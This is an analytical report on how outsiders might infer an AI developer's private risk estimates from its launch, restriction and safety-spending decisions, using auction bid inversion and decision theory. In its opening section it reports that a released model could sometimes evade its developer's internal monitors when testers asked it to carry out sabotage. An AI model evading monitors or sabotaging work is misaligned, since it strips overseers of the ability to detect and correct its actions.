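# Inferring an AI developer's private risk assessment from its choices under competition

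## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build advanced AI systems form their own estimates of how dangerous those systems are. Outsiders cannot check those estimates, but they can see which systems the companies release, how long they hold one back, what they restrict and how much they spend on safeguards. Economists who study auctions have a similar problem when they want to know a firm's cost of doing a job but can see only its bid, and over several decades they have developed methods for inferring the cost from the bid. Whether those methods also work for AI developers is much less settled, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of a developer's private risk assessment inferred from its choices.

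A launch from September 2026 shows the problem. OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the development and release, and that it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later it released the model. It conceded in the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Citing the company's documentation,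 the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical.

What can an outsider conclude from the launch of GPT-6 Astra about OpenAI's own estimate of the risk? The people in charge may think that the safeguards work and little danger remains. They may think the danger is considerable but expect other people to bear most of it. Or they may expect a competitor to release something similar within weeks, so that holding back would lose sales and prevent very little harm. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that, on the day of the launch, OpenAI claimed Astra surpasses the most advanced models of its rival Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another explanation in an interview, saying that the risks are real and that the only proper way to deal with them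 is to ship products and learn. All of these beliefs lead to the same launch, but they imply very different estimates of the risk.

### Why statements do not settle it

Outsiders cannot check whether a company's statements about risk match what its decision-makers believe. Outside testers can measure some of what a model can do, and anyone can count the harm afterwards, but neither reveals the probability of harm that the decision-makers had in mind when they decided.

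*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint on optimal regulation, models a regulator and a developer who disagree about how much harm an AI system will do. The regulator cannot observe what the developer believes. The standard economic remedy for harm to third parties, such as pollution, is a tax matched to the harm, but it fails here because the developer's response to the tax depends on those beliefs. The paper's solution does not require the regulator to learn them. The regulator either permits release or first requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether the system may be released to everyone.

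That is a sensible way to write a rule, but it doesn't answer the question asked here. Guerreiro and his co-authors assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society. Someone trying to infer a particular developer's view of the risk would want to find out whether that developer is more optimistic, and by how much. Their model also has only one developer, so it leaves out competitive pressure.

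A developer can gain from either understating or overstating risk, so we can't infer its private assessment by simply adding some extra risk to every public statement. Reassurance helps with customers and regulators, but a company that calls its model dangerous is also telling investors that the model is powerful. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. It is hard to say whether that line overstates or understates what the company's leaders think.

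People within a company can also disagree about risk. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays an Axios investigation that cited more than two dozen sources. Axios reported that staff at both companies had warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and that some feared their leaders would put profit first. This report therefore uses *private risk assessment* to mean the estimate of harm's probability and size that decision-makers act on. An engineer's fears count only to the extent that they influence the decision-makers.

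### What a choice adds, and what it leaves out

Choices look like better evidence than statements because a company gives something up to make them. A delay, for example, loses revenue. OpenAI put extra monitoring on all use of Astra that involves tools, which OpenAI says takes a significant amount of computing power, and it accepted that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A company that thought the danger negligible would have had less reason to accept any of this. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but an outsider would learn more if the company actually held back, because that would require a sacrifice that the remark did not.

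"Less reason" is not "no reason", of course. Safeguards can also please a regulator or protect a brand. To get from an action to a belief, an analyst needs an account of four things:

- What the player knows. Economists sum this up as a *signal*: the player's private information, boiled down to one number. For a builder it might be an engineer's estimate of the cost of a job. For an AI developer it would be test results, near misses and expert judgement, all rolled together. A higher signal will always mean a higher cost or a higher risk.
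- What the player can do. A builder names a price. A developer can release, delay, restrict access, add safeguards or stop.
- What the player gains or loses from each action, including the part of any harm that falls on the player itself.
- What the player expects its rivals to do. A delay looks very different to a developer that is a year ahead and to one that is a week ahead.

The analyst sees the action and has to supply the rest from data or, where there is none, by assumption. In *Empirical Models of Auctions*, a survey of how economists do this with bids, Athey and Haile (2006) distinguish economic assumptions, such as that bidders respond sensibly to one another and are risk-neutral, from mathematical conveniences, such as that costs follow a bell curve. Much of the progress they describe came from dropping the conveniences. The economic assumptions mostly remain, and it is hard to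 see how analysts could drop them entirely, because without some claim about what a player is trying to achieve, its action could fit any belief.

### Equilibrium

Expectations about rivals, the fourth item on the list, are as unobservable as estimates of risk. Economists usually deal with this by assuming *equilibrium*. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does for each signal it might receive. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player does as well as it can, given its information and correct expectations of how rivals behave.

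Suppose two firms bid to build a road, and the lower bidder wins and is paid the price it bid. Each firm bids somewhat more than its cost, and adds a larger margin if it expects the other to bid high. The firms are in equilibrium when neither would want to change its rule for setting prices after learning the other's rule. Neither needs to know the other's cost.

The phrase "correct expectations" matters in this definition because it lets an analyst use data on how rivals behaved in place of what the firm thought they would do. If the firm's expectations were wrong, that substitution fails. AI developers have had much less chance to learn what to expect from their rivals than firms that have bid against each other for years, because the systems they release are unlike any before them.

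### Identification

A hidden quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value under the stated assumptions. If it is not identified, collecting more data of that kind will not be enough to determine it.

Suppose, for example, that the price for a road contract starts high and falls until only one firm is still willing to do the job, and that each firm stays in until the price reaches its own cost. The final price is then the second-lowest cost among the bidders. An analyst has the final prices from thousands of such auctions, averaging 8 million dollars, but no record of how many firms took part. If there were two firms, with costs spread evenly and independently between 4 and 10 million, the average price would be 8 million. It would also be 8 million if there were five firms, with costs spread the same way between 6 and 12 million. The typical firm's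 cost is 7 million in the first case and 9 million in the second.

The analyst can't infer firms' costs from prices alone, even from the full distribution of prices, because for any number of firms some distribution of costs would produce exactly those prices. Knowing how many firms bid would solve this problem. As Athey and Haile point out, an analyst can't interpret a bid without knowing whether it was the second highest of 2 or of 22, at least when nothing else about the auction is recorded.

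Sometimes the data can only narrow a value to a range, called a *bound*. A bound is probably the most one should hope to infer about an AI developer's private risk assessment.

### Private and interdependent costs

Costs are *private* when learning a rival's information would not change a firm's estimate of its own cost, and *interdependent* when it would.

A road contract is the usual example of private costs. A paving company's cost for the job depends on its own crews and machines and its depot's distance from the site. If it saw a competitor's worksheets, it would learn how that competitor was likely to bid, but nothing new about its own costs.

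An oil tract is different because the oil is the same whichever company wins the right to drill. Each bidder has its own survey of the seabed, and a rival's poor survey results are a reason for it to lower its own estimate of the tract's value. The companies are buying something, so the unknown is a value rather than a cost, but the logic is the same with the signs reversed. Economists call an unknown quantity that is identical for everyone a pure common value or, in the present setting, a *pure common cost*.

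In symbols, let Cᵢ be player i's cost and X₁, …, Xₙ the signals of all n players, and write E[ ] for an expected value given the information after the bar. Costs are private if

E[Cᵢ | X₁, …, Xₙ] = E[Cᵢ | Xᵢ] for every player i,

so that the other signals add nothing once a player knows its own. They are interdependent if the left-hand side rises with every player's signal. This is the definition of Athey and Haile turned from values into costs. They use "common values" for the whole interdependent class and note that other authors say "interdependent".

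Whether costs are private depends on whether useful information about them is spread among the players, not on whether the costs move together. Two paving companies may both suffer when asphalt becomes more expensive, but their costs are still private as long as neither knows anything about the future price of asphalt that the other doesn't.

For AI developers, part of this cost is plausibly common. The *hazard* is the true probability that a system causes serious harm. If two companies build similar systems by similar methods, their hazards are likely to be similar, so one company's alarming test result should worry the other. Other parts of a developer's cost seem private, such as its exposure to lawsuits or the state of its own security. Most real cases probably involve both kinds of cost, which complicates the inference because each kind needs a different correction.

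### The correspondence with auctions

The best comparison is an auction for a contract, where the lowest price wins. Just as a builder with a low estimate of its costs can bid low and take the job, a developer with a low estimate of the danger can release early, or with fewer safeguards, and take the market.

| In a contract auction | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Bid | Decision about speed, release or safety |
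| Low bid | Fast release, or release with few safeguards |
| Cost of doing the job | Expected harm borne by the developer |
| Signal about the cost | Private information about the risk |
| Rival bidders | Rival developers |
| Winning the contract | Reaching the market or the frontier first |

The words "borne by the developer" matter because a developer's behaviour responds to the losses it expects to bear itself. If a system might do a billion dollars of damage and its developer expects to lose a hundred million through lawsuits, lost customers and its own conscience, the developer responds to the hundred million. To estimate the risk to the public, anyone who infers that number must still work out what share of the harm it represents.

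AI development resembles an auction only loosely. No auctioneer collects all the developers' decisions at one moment, compares them and declares the contest over. Developers move one after another while watching each other, and several can succeed at once. There are no fixed rules either. A builder submits a single number in a prescribed form, whereas a developer chooses what kind of move to make. For example, OpenAI planned to make Astra available while at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers, and it is not obvious whether that counts as a high bid or a low one.

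A builder knows what the contract covers and what it will pay, but an AI developer has no announced prize and has to guess what being first is worth. A hasty release may therefore reflect high hopes of revenue rather than a low estimate of danger. This is perhaps the most serious gap, because an outsider who sees only the release cannot tell the two apart.

The data are also more limited. Auction economists typically work with many auctions that they can treat as independent. Major AI releases are few and come from the same handful of companies, and each release changes the conditions for the next.

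### The order of the argument

The argument begins with a single developer that has no competitors and the range of risk estimates consistent with one of its decisions. It then adds competing bidders, first with private costs and then with interdependent ones. Interdependent costs introduce the winner's curse, in which winning is bad news because it shows that rivals were less optimistic. The argument then turns to exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that an observed variable affects one part of the problem, such as a rival's behaviour, without directly affecting the part to be inferred.

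The report then moves from the auction to a race, where launching first or holding back can mean something different. Next, it covers two further difficulties, that developers may misjudge their rivals and that they may know outsiders are interpreting their decisions. It ends with the actual launches, delays and pauses of AI companies, because what one can learn from them depends on all the earlier analysis.

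## What a single decision reveals about a risk estimate

Take a developer with no rivals and one finished system, which it can either launch or shelve. Launching brings it a gain of B, meaning everything it would get from the launch and would not get otherwise. By its own estimate, the system will cause serious harm with probability p, and the developer will then lose L. As before, L covers only the loss that the developer itself bears. If the developer simply compares the gain with the expected loss, it launches when

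B ≥ pL,

so an outsider who sees the launch can conclude that p is at most B/L.

Suppose the gain is $2 billion and the loss is $40 billion. The launch then implies that the developer puts the risk at 5% or less, but we can't tell how much less. It would launch whether it put the risk at 4.9% or at one in a million. If the developer had shelved the system, we could conclude only that its estimate was at least 5%.

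Even the 5% limit depends on numbers that the outsider has to supply. An analyst who assumes that L is $400 billion will take the same launch as evidence that p is at most 0.5%. One who assumes $4 billion gets a limit of 50%, which rules out very little. Overstating the loss therefore makes the developer look more confident in its system than the launch warrants. This is an easy mistake because people who worry about AI tend to think of all the damage a system could do.

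### Limited releases

A developer usually has options between launching and shelving. Suppose it could restrict the system to selected customers, which would bring in 60% of the gain with only 20% of the risk. In billions of dollars, its expected payoffs are:

- 2 − 40p from a full release
- 1.2 − 8p from a limited release
- 0 from holding the system back

Full release is best if p is below 2.5%, holding back is best if p is above 15%, and a limited release is best in between. An outsider who sees a limited release can therefore put the estimate between 2.5% and 15%. The extra option also lowers the maximum estimate implied by a full release from 5% to 2.5%, because the developer could have avoided most of the risk by giving up $800 million and chose not to.

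These limits depend on how much risk the developer thinks the restrictions remove. If the restrictions cut the gain and the risk by the same percentage, a limited release would never beat both alternatives. A developer might also start with a few users to learn how dangerous the system is, as in the trials that Guerreiro and his co-authors propose, even if its current estimate were below 2.5%. OpenAI's initial limits on Astra's cybersecurity capabilities could have had either purpose, or both.

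### Safety spending

A developer also chooses how much to spend on safeguards, and a sum of money can carry more information than a choice among three options. Suppose that spending x lowers the risk from p₀ to p₀e^(−kx), where k measures how well the safeguards work. With x in billions of dollars and k = 0.5, each extra billion removes about 39% of whatever risk remains. The developer wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its expected loss:

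x + p₀e^(−kx)L.

It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when kLp₀e^(−kx) = 1. The risk that remains is then

p₀e^(−kx) = 1/(kL).

With k = 0.5 and L = $40 billion, the remaining risk is 5%. If we also know that the developer spent $2 billion on safeguards, we can calculate its estimate of the risk without them, p₀, as 5% × e^(0.5 × 2), or about 13.6%. The remaining risk does not depend on p₀, because a developer with a more dangerous system spends more and ends up with the same 5%.

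All of this requires knowing what the developer believes k to be. The table holds the spending at $2 billion and the loss at $40 billion and varies only k.

| k (per $ billion) | Remaining risk | Risk without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 30.5% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 68.2% |

The right-hand column is high at both ends. If safeguards barely work, only a high initial risk would justify spending $2 billion on them. If they work very well, the first billion removes most of the risk, and only a high initial risk would justify spending the second. The lowest estimate that fits this spending is 13.6%, at k = 0.5, so an analyst who trusted the formula and knew L could conclude that the developer's initial estimate was at least that high, even without knowing k. Without relying on the formula, the analyst could still conclude that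 it was at least 5%, since it makes no sense to spend $2 billion to reduce an expected loss of less than $2 billion. But without knowing k, the analyst can say very little about the risk that remains after the spending, which is probably what the public most wants to know.

A developer that spends nothing on safeguards is even harder to interpret. It may think that its system is harmless, or that the system is dangerous but no available safeguard would help.

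In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones works in the opposite direction, from the risk to the spending. He calculates what society should pay to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. In his model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the effectiveness of the spending multiplied by the size of the risk and by the value people place on the rest of their lives. His cautious figures are an effectiveness of 0.01 (1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level), a risk of 1% and a value of 180 years' consumption, which give a ratio of 1.8%. Someone who saw only the 1.8% could not work out the risk, because a 10% risk with spending a tenth as effective gives the same ratio.

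Jones is very unsure how effective spending would be. In his simulations, spending an entire year's GDP eliminates anywhere between 0 and 99% of the removable risk. He also allows for some risk that no amount of money can remove. A developer's safety budget is evidence only about the risk that it thinks money can reduce. If half of the developer's initial risk were irremovable, the same $2 billion would imply an initial estimate of about 27%, with about 19% remaining.

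### Whose loss counts

Limited liability can make the developer's own loss much smaller than the damage, because shareholders don't have to pay for damage beyond what the company owns. If a company is worth $40 billion and its system does $400 billion of damage, the owners lose $40 billion. Someone acting purely for the owners would use that figure, so the launch implies a risk estimate of at most 5%. The analyst who arrived at 0.5% mistakenly used the full $400 billion.

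Because of the cap, an outsider also can't tell from the owners' choices whether they expect $400 billion in damage or $4 trillion. Either would make the company worthless, and its owners would lose the same amount. In the extreme case, the owners of a company on the verge of failure have so little left to lose that they might approve a launch they expected to end badly.

Decision-makers may care about people outside the company, but we don't know how much. Jones notes that American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy, so the lives of some 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion. A developer that gave those lives their full weight, and feared an outcome that would kill everyone in the country, would launch for a gain of $2 billion only if it estimated the risk at below about one in 1.7 million. If it also counted $2 trillion of benefits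 to other people, such as better medicines, it would launch at any risk up to about one in 1,700. A developer that considered only its own $2 billion gain and $40 billion loss would accept a risk of up to 5%. An outsider who sees a launch can't tell how the developer weighed other people's interests.

What a launch reveals about p also depends on the company's attitude to risk. Under the rule B ≥ pL, a loss of $40 billion is exactly forty times as bad as a loss of $1 billion, but a company with $50 billion might consider it much more than forty times as bad. Suppose the company cares about percentage changes in its wealth, so that going from $50 billion to $25 billion is as bad as going from $25 billion to $12.5 billion (economists call this logarithmic utility). It would then launch only if p were below about 2.7%. A founder who enjoys a gamble, or who cares about little except building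 the technology, might launch even if p were well over 5%.

### Probability and stakes

Better information about a company's finances would help with some of this, but the main obstacle would remain because p and L enter the launch rule only as a product. A 5% chance of losing $40 billion and a 0.5% chance of losing $400 billion both give an expected loss of $2 billion, so they lead to the same decision. Decision theorists call the general form of this problem *state-dependent utility*.

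Much of modern decision theory rests on the idea that we can learn how likely a person thinks an event is by watching how they bet. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea its best-known form in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they gave every event a probability and then maximised expected utility. We can infer a single set of probabilities from those choices only if we assume that a given payoff is worth the same to the person however events turn out.

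The economist Robert Aumann challenged that assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts the example he and Savage discussed. A woman privately thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money will be worth more to her if he recovers, because she can spend it with him. Suppose it would be worth twice as much. When she compares a bet on his recovery with a bet against it, odds of 1 to 9 then count as 2 to 9, so she bets like someone who puts his chances at 18%. An observer who doesn't know how much more the money would be worth to her can't work out the 10% from the 18%. Savage conceded to Aumann that "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it until something better came along.

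The proof that bets alone can't settle the matter is short. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, starts from a person who gives an event probability p and a payoff utility u. Now replace p with some other probability q, and u with (p/q)u. Since

q × (p/q)u = pu,

the expected utility is the same as before. If we make this change for every possible outcome, choosing any new set of probabilities above zero that add up to 1, the person's choices all stay the same. The probabilities are therefore not identified.

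Baccelli credits Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane with an example that uses two currencies. Suppose a euro will buy one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. Someone who bets in dollars as though the event had an even chance will bet in euros as though its chance were one in three. Their opinion about the event is the same, and an observer who sees only the bets has no reason to prefer one currency to the other.

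For most business risks this problem is manageable. After a warehouse fire, money is worth about as much to the owners as it was before, and past fires give a fair idea of the loss. The problem is much worse when the bad outcome would destroy the company or kill its owners. An executive would pay almost nothing for a bet that pays a million dollars if humans go extinct, however likely they thought extinction was. Shares in the company are no better as a stake, since they would be worthless too. There are also no past cases that show how bad the decision-makers would consider such a loss, so the analyst can only guess at L.

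The economist Jacques Drèze proposed a way around the problem, which Baccelli reconstructs, for cases where people can influence the probability of an event as well as bet on it. Developers influence the probability of harm when they pay for safeguards. If a developer is willing to pay up to $400 million to lower the risk by one percentage point, it must expect to lose about $40 billion if the harm occurs. An outsider could combine that figure with the launch decision to get a limit on p without guessing at L. But this works only if we know the developer expected $400 million to lower the risk by one percentage point, and we can't observe that belief either. Baccelli's proof also assumes that influencing the probability costs nothing, or at least costs the same however people do it, which isn't true of safety spending. He argues that choices can reveal some people's beliefs even without such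 influence, for example if they consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by whichever is worst for that option. But he considers the problem unsolvable for someone who has a single probability, maximises expected utility and can't influence the outcome.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add evidence about what people would choose if the probabilities had hypothetical values. For example, an analyst could ask a developer whether it would launch if the risk were 10%. Because the question fixes the probability, the answer tells the analyst about the stakes, and the analyst can then infer the developer's belief from its real choices. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this method requires an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and does not guarantee a unique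 answer, though a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that system, in which people also rank lotteries that specify both what happens and what they receive. Nobody can offer a developer a lottery over whether its system causes a catastrophe, so this evidence would have to come from answers to hypothetical questions.

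Tsakas proposes a cleverer method. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and has a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. The analyst offers his wife bets on which treatment he got, one set that applies if he recovers and another if he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which treatment he had, so her bets reveal her beliefs. If she puts the chance of a placebo at 20% given that he recovers and 60% given that he doesn't, these beliefs imply that she gives him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is the same as his chance without any trial.

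A similar method might work for a developer if the harm were one that the developer would survive. The method would need the developer's cooperation, though, and it would fail for a catastrophe that left nobody alive to collect the winnings.

### Asking for the estimate

If choices can't separate probabilities from stakes, an obvious alternative is to ask people for their probabilities. In *Measuring Expectations*, the econometrician Charles Manski (2004) argues for combining such answers with data on choices. He shows how choices alone can mislead using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign that people care about fairness. But a selfish proposer who expects the other player to reject low offers will also offer half. Manski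 considers six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations, and finds that four of the six offer an even split.

Economists have usually inferred people's preferences from their choices by assuming that their expectations are objectively correct. Manski finds this assumption implausible even for students estimating what a degree will earn them, since labour economists can't agree on the answer. It is even less plausible for the dangers of advanced AI. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and these estimates are themselves opinions. Assuming that a developer's estimate is correct would also presuppose the estimate we are trying to infer.

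Manski reports that surveys asking people for probabilities work better than economists expected. People are as willing to answer in percentages as in words, and they use the whole scale from 0 to 100. In a study from the 1960s, consumers' stated probabilities of buying a car or a household appliance predicted their later purchases better than yes-or-no answers did. Manski looked for a scientific basis for economists' distrust of such questions and found little.

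But the people in these surveys had little to gain by misleading anyone. An AI company may have a lot to gain, so it is unclear whether to believe what it says. Manski knew of only one survey that had asked firms for probabilities, an Italian one about demand for their products. A firm can probably answer that more freely than a question about whether its product might kill people.

A stated estimate can still be useful alongside a choice, because the two may conflict. Suppose a developer says the risk of harm is 10% and launches for a gain of $2 billion. This implies that it expects to lose no more than $20 billion if the harm occurs. If we have good reason to think it would lose $40 billion, either the statement is wrong or we have misunderstood why it launched. However, this check can't detect an understated risk, because a developer that wants to sound reassuring can state any figure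 below 5% without contradicting its decision to launch.

Research on the pay for dangerous jobs gives some reason to doubt economists who say we should believe what people do and ignore what they say. Suppose a job with an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year pays $1,000 a year more than a safer one. A worker who is only just willing to take it appears to value their life at $10 million. The reasoning is the same as in the launch rule, except that the analyst takes the probability from accident records and solves for the stakes.

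Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, give several reasons to distrust the result. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in ways the data don't record, so part of the extra pay may compensate for something other than the risk. The people who take these jobs have unusual preferences, and people in general are bad at judging small changes in their risk of death. The researchers conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour is "not automatically superior" to asking about them. They instead had roughly 2,900 Americans choose between pairs of written life stories that differed in income, length of life and other respects, so the respondents didn't have to judge probabilities.

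Inference from a launch has similar weaknesses. A launch may bring prestige and new recruits as well as revenue, so an analyst who counts only the revenue will underestimate B. The people who run AI companies are also atypical, since someone who found the danger intolerable would probably have chosen other work. Labour economists at least have accident records and data on thousands of workers in different jobs at different wages, whereas the analyst has one decision and no record of how much the feared disaster would harm the people who made that decision.

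## Recovering private costs from competing bids

A launch puts only an upper limit on a developer's risk estimate, but a bid can be more informative. The bidder chooses from a continuous range of prices, and if it asks too much, a rival takes the job. Under the right assumptions, only one cost makes a given price the bidder's best choice. Economists call calculating that cost from the price *bid inversion*.

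In a first-price procurement auction, each firm submits a sealed price for a job such as repaving a road. The lowest bidder gets the job and receives the price it bid.

### Margin against the chance of winning

A firm with cost c that bids b makes b − c if it wins and nothing if it loses. A higher bid increases the margin but lowers the chance of winning. Suppose the firm's cost is $0.40 million and it has one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0.50 million and $1 million.

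| Bid | Margin | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.16 |

The best bid is 0.70. If the firm asked for 0.01 more, it would earn the extra 0.01 in the 60% of cases where it wins, a gain of 0.006. But it would lose the job, and the 0.30 margin, in another 2% of cases, a loss of 0.006. An analyst who knows how the rival bids can therefore infer the firm's cost from its bid. If the firm bid 0.70, its cost must be 0.40, because at any other cost the gain and the loss would not balance.

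The general version has n bidders whose costs are private, independent of one another and spread in the same way. Let G(b) be the probability that a particular rival bids b or less. Let g(b) be the density of that rival's bids at b, which measures how tightly they cluster around that price. The firm wins if all n − 1 rivals bid more than b, so its expected profit is

(b − c)(1 − G(b))ⁿ⁻¹.

If the firm raises its bid slightly, it gains (1 − G(b))ⁿ⁻¹ per extra dollar, since it collects the dollar only if it wins. It loses its margin multiplied by the rate at which its chance of winning falls, which is (n − 1)g(b)(1 − G(b))ⁿ⁻². At the best bid these are equal, and rearranging gives

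c = b − (1/(n − 1)) × (1 − G(b))/g(b).

Everything after the minus sign is the firm's margin. The margin is larger when the firm has fewer rivals and when few rival bids lie close to b, because the firm can then raise its price with little risk of being undercut. Athey and Haile point out that economists already knew this condition from markets with a few large firms. In an auction, the chance of winning takes the place of the quantity a firm trades.

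### Why this was an advance

An analyst can infer a firm's cost by working out how a firm with each possible cost would bid, then finding the cost that matches the observed bid. This is difficult because a firm's best strategy depends on how its rivals bid, which depends on their costs, and the analyst doesn't know those either. Early researchers dealt with this by assuming that the distribution of costs had a particular mathematical form. *Econometrics of First-Price Auctions* (Laffont, Ossard and Vuong, 1995) used simulations to estimate the parameters of such models. If the assumed form is wrong, the estimated costs can be wrong however many bids the analyst has.

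*Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed that the analyst can avoid assuming any such form. In equilibrium, each firm responds as well as it can to its rivals' bids, which the analyst can see. The right-hand side of the formula contains only an observed bid, the number of bidders, and two features of the bid distribution that the analyst can estimate from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to solve for the equilibrium strategy. The paper proved that the bids and the number of bidders identify the distribution of costs.

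The formula also makes the assumption of equilibrium a little easier to believe. To choose its best bid, a contractor only needs to know roughly how often a given price wins, and a contractor with some experience may well know that. It doesn't have to derive the equilibrium strategy. Outside simple examples, that would mean solving a differential equation, which few contractors do before they bid.

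Suppose two bidders have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids (1 + c)/2, halfway between its cost and 1, so the bids are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1. For a bid of 0.70, G is 0.40 and g is 2, so the formula gives

c = 0.70 − 0.60/2 = 0.40.

This is correct, since a firm with a cost of 0.40 does bid 0.70. Now suppose that another analyst has the same bids but believes that there were five bidders in each auction. The formula then implies a margin only a quarter as large:

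c = 0.70 − (1/4) × 0.60/2 = 0.625.

The second analyst misjudges the competition and so overstates the cost by more than half. If the comparison with auctions holds, an outsider who thinks an AI developer had more close rivals than it did will attribute too much of the developer's haste to competition, and therefore overestimate the danger the developer saw.

Even a perfect inversion would recover only pL, the harm that the developer expects to bear, so separating p from L would still be difficult.

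### From bids to costs

In practice, the analyst goes through four steps:

1. Collect auctions for similar jobs with the same number of bidders, and adjust for any differences that appear in the records, such as the length of the road.
2. Estimate G(b) as the share of bids at or below b, and estimate g(b) from the number of bids near b, giving closer bids more weight. Statisticians call the second of these a kernel estimate, and it works like a smoothed histogram.
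3. Put each bid into the formula to get the cost of the firm that made it.
4. Pool the inferred costs and estimate their distribution.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating g. Counting only bids very close to b may leave too few for a reliable estimate, but including bids further away averages over prices at which competition differs. The lowest and highest bids are the hardest to invert because there are other bids on only one side of them. The analyst can partly check the results, because firms with higher costs should bid higher. If the inferred costs fall as the bids rise, an assumption or an estimate is wrong.

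Sometimes the records contain only the winning bids. Athey and Haile explain that these are enough to recover the bidders' costs if costs are independent, the bidders are alike and the analyst knows how many there were. With two bidders, the winning bid is the lower one, so it is above 0.70 only if both bids are. If 36% of winning bids are above 0.70, then 60% of all bids must be above 0.70, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. *Nonparametric Identification of First-Price Auction with Unobserved Competition* (2019) recommends using only the winning bids when the analyst has reason to doubt that the recorded bids are genuine.

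### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula depends on six assumptions, and some are easier to relax than others.

- Costs are private and independent. If they are private but tend to move together, a firm with a high cost should expect its rivals to bid high too. The analyst can allow for this by estimating how rivals bid at each level of the firm's own bid, as long as the data include every bid. If costs are interdependent, the formula recovers the firm's *pivotal expected cost*, meaning the cost it would expect if its bid exactly tied with the best rival bid.
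- Bidders are alike. A large contractor with a depot next to the site will not bid like a small one from the next county. The analyst then has to estimate a separate G and g for each rival j, and the firm's margin becomes 1 divided by the sum of gⱼ(b)/(1 − Gⱼ(b)) over all its rivals.
- Bidders are risk-neutral. A risk-averse firm accepts a smaller margin for a better chance of winning, so the formula makes its cost look too low. The bids alone don't reveal how risk-averse it is, as *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders* shows.
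- Bidders are in equilibrium. A firm that fears more competition than it has will bid low, and the analyst will conclude that its costs are low.
- The auctions are comparable. If the bidders know that one site is rocky and the analyst doesn't, the analyst will mistake a difference between jobs for uncertainty about rivals, and get the margin wrong.
- The analyst knows the number of rivals, and so do the bidders. *Not Knowing the Competition* examines auctions held by New Mexico's State Land Office between 2005 and 2014, and models bidders as unsure how many rivals will take part. A firm that turns out to be the only bidder may still have bid as though it had competition. An analyst who used the actual number of bidders would misread its bid.

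Most of these failures are not obvious from the bids. For example, a risk-averse firm with high costs and a risk-neutral firm with low costs can submit the same price. Analysts therefore have good reason to test the method in settings where they already know the firms' costs.

### A test with known values

Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, tested the method on bids from a laboratory experiment that Dyer, Kagel and Levin had run in the 1980s. Eighteen MBA students at the University of Houston, in three groups of six, bid to buy an item, and the highest bid won. The unknown was each bidder's value rather than cost, so the formula adds the bidder's margin to the bid instead of subtracting it. The experimenters gave each student a random value between $0 and $30 in every round, and paid the winner that value minus the winning bid. Each student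 submitted one bid for a three-bidder auction and another for a six-bidder auction, and a coin toss decided which counted. Bajari and Hortaçsu left out the first four of the 28 rounds, which gave them about 400 bids for each number of bidders.

In equilibrium, risk-neutral students would have bid two-thirds of their value with three bidders and five-sixths with six. The real students tended to bid more. Their bids were off by an average of $2.55 with three bidders and $0.94 with six, which cost a student only about 36 cents and 5 cents of expected profit per auction, respectively.

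Bajari and Hortaçsu then set the true values aside and estimated them from the bids under five assumptions about how the students behaved. The first two assumed that the students were risk-neutral, all following the same strategy in the first and different strategies in the second. The third assumed that they were risk-averse. The fourth assumed that they learned their chances of winning from the bids they had seen so far. The fifth assumed that they made random mistakes, more often when a mistake would lose them less money, which economists call a *quantal response equilibrium*.

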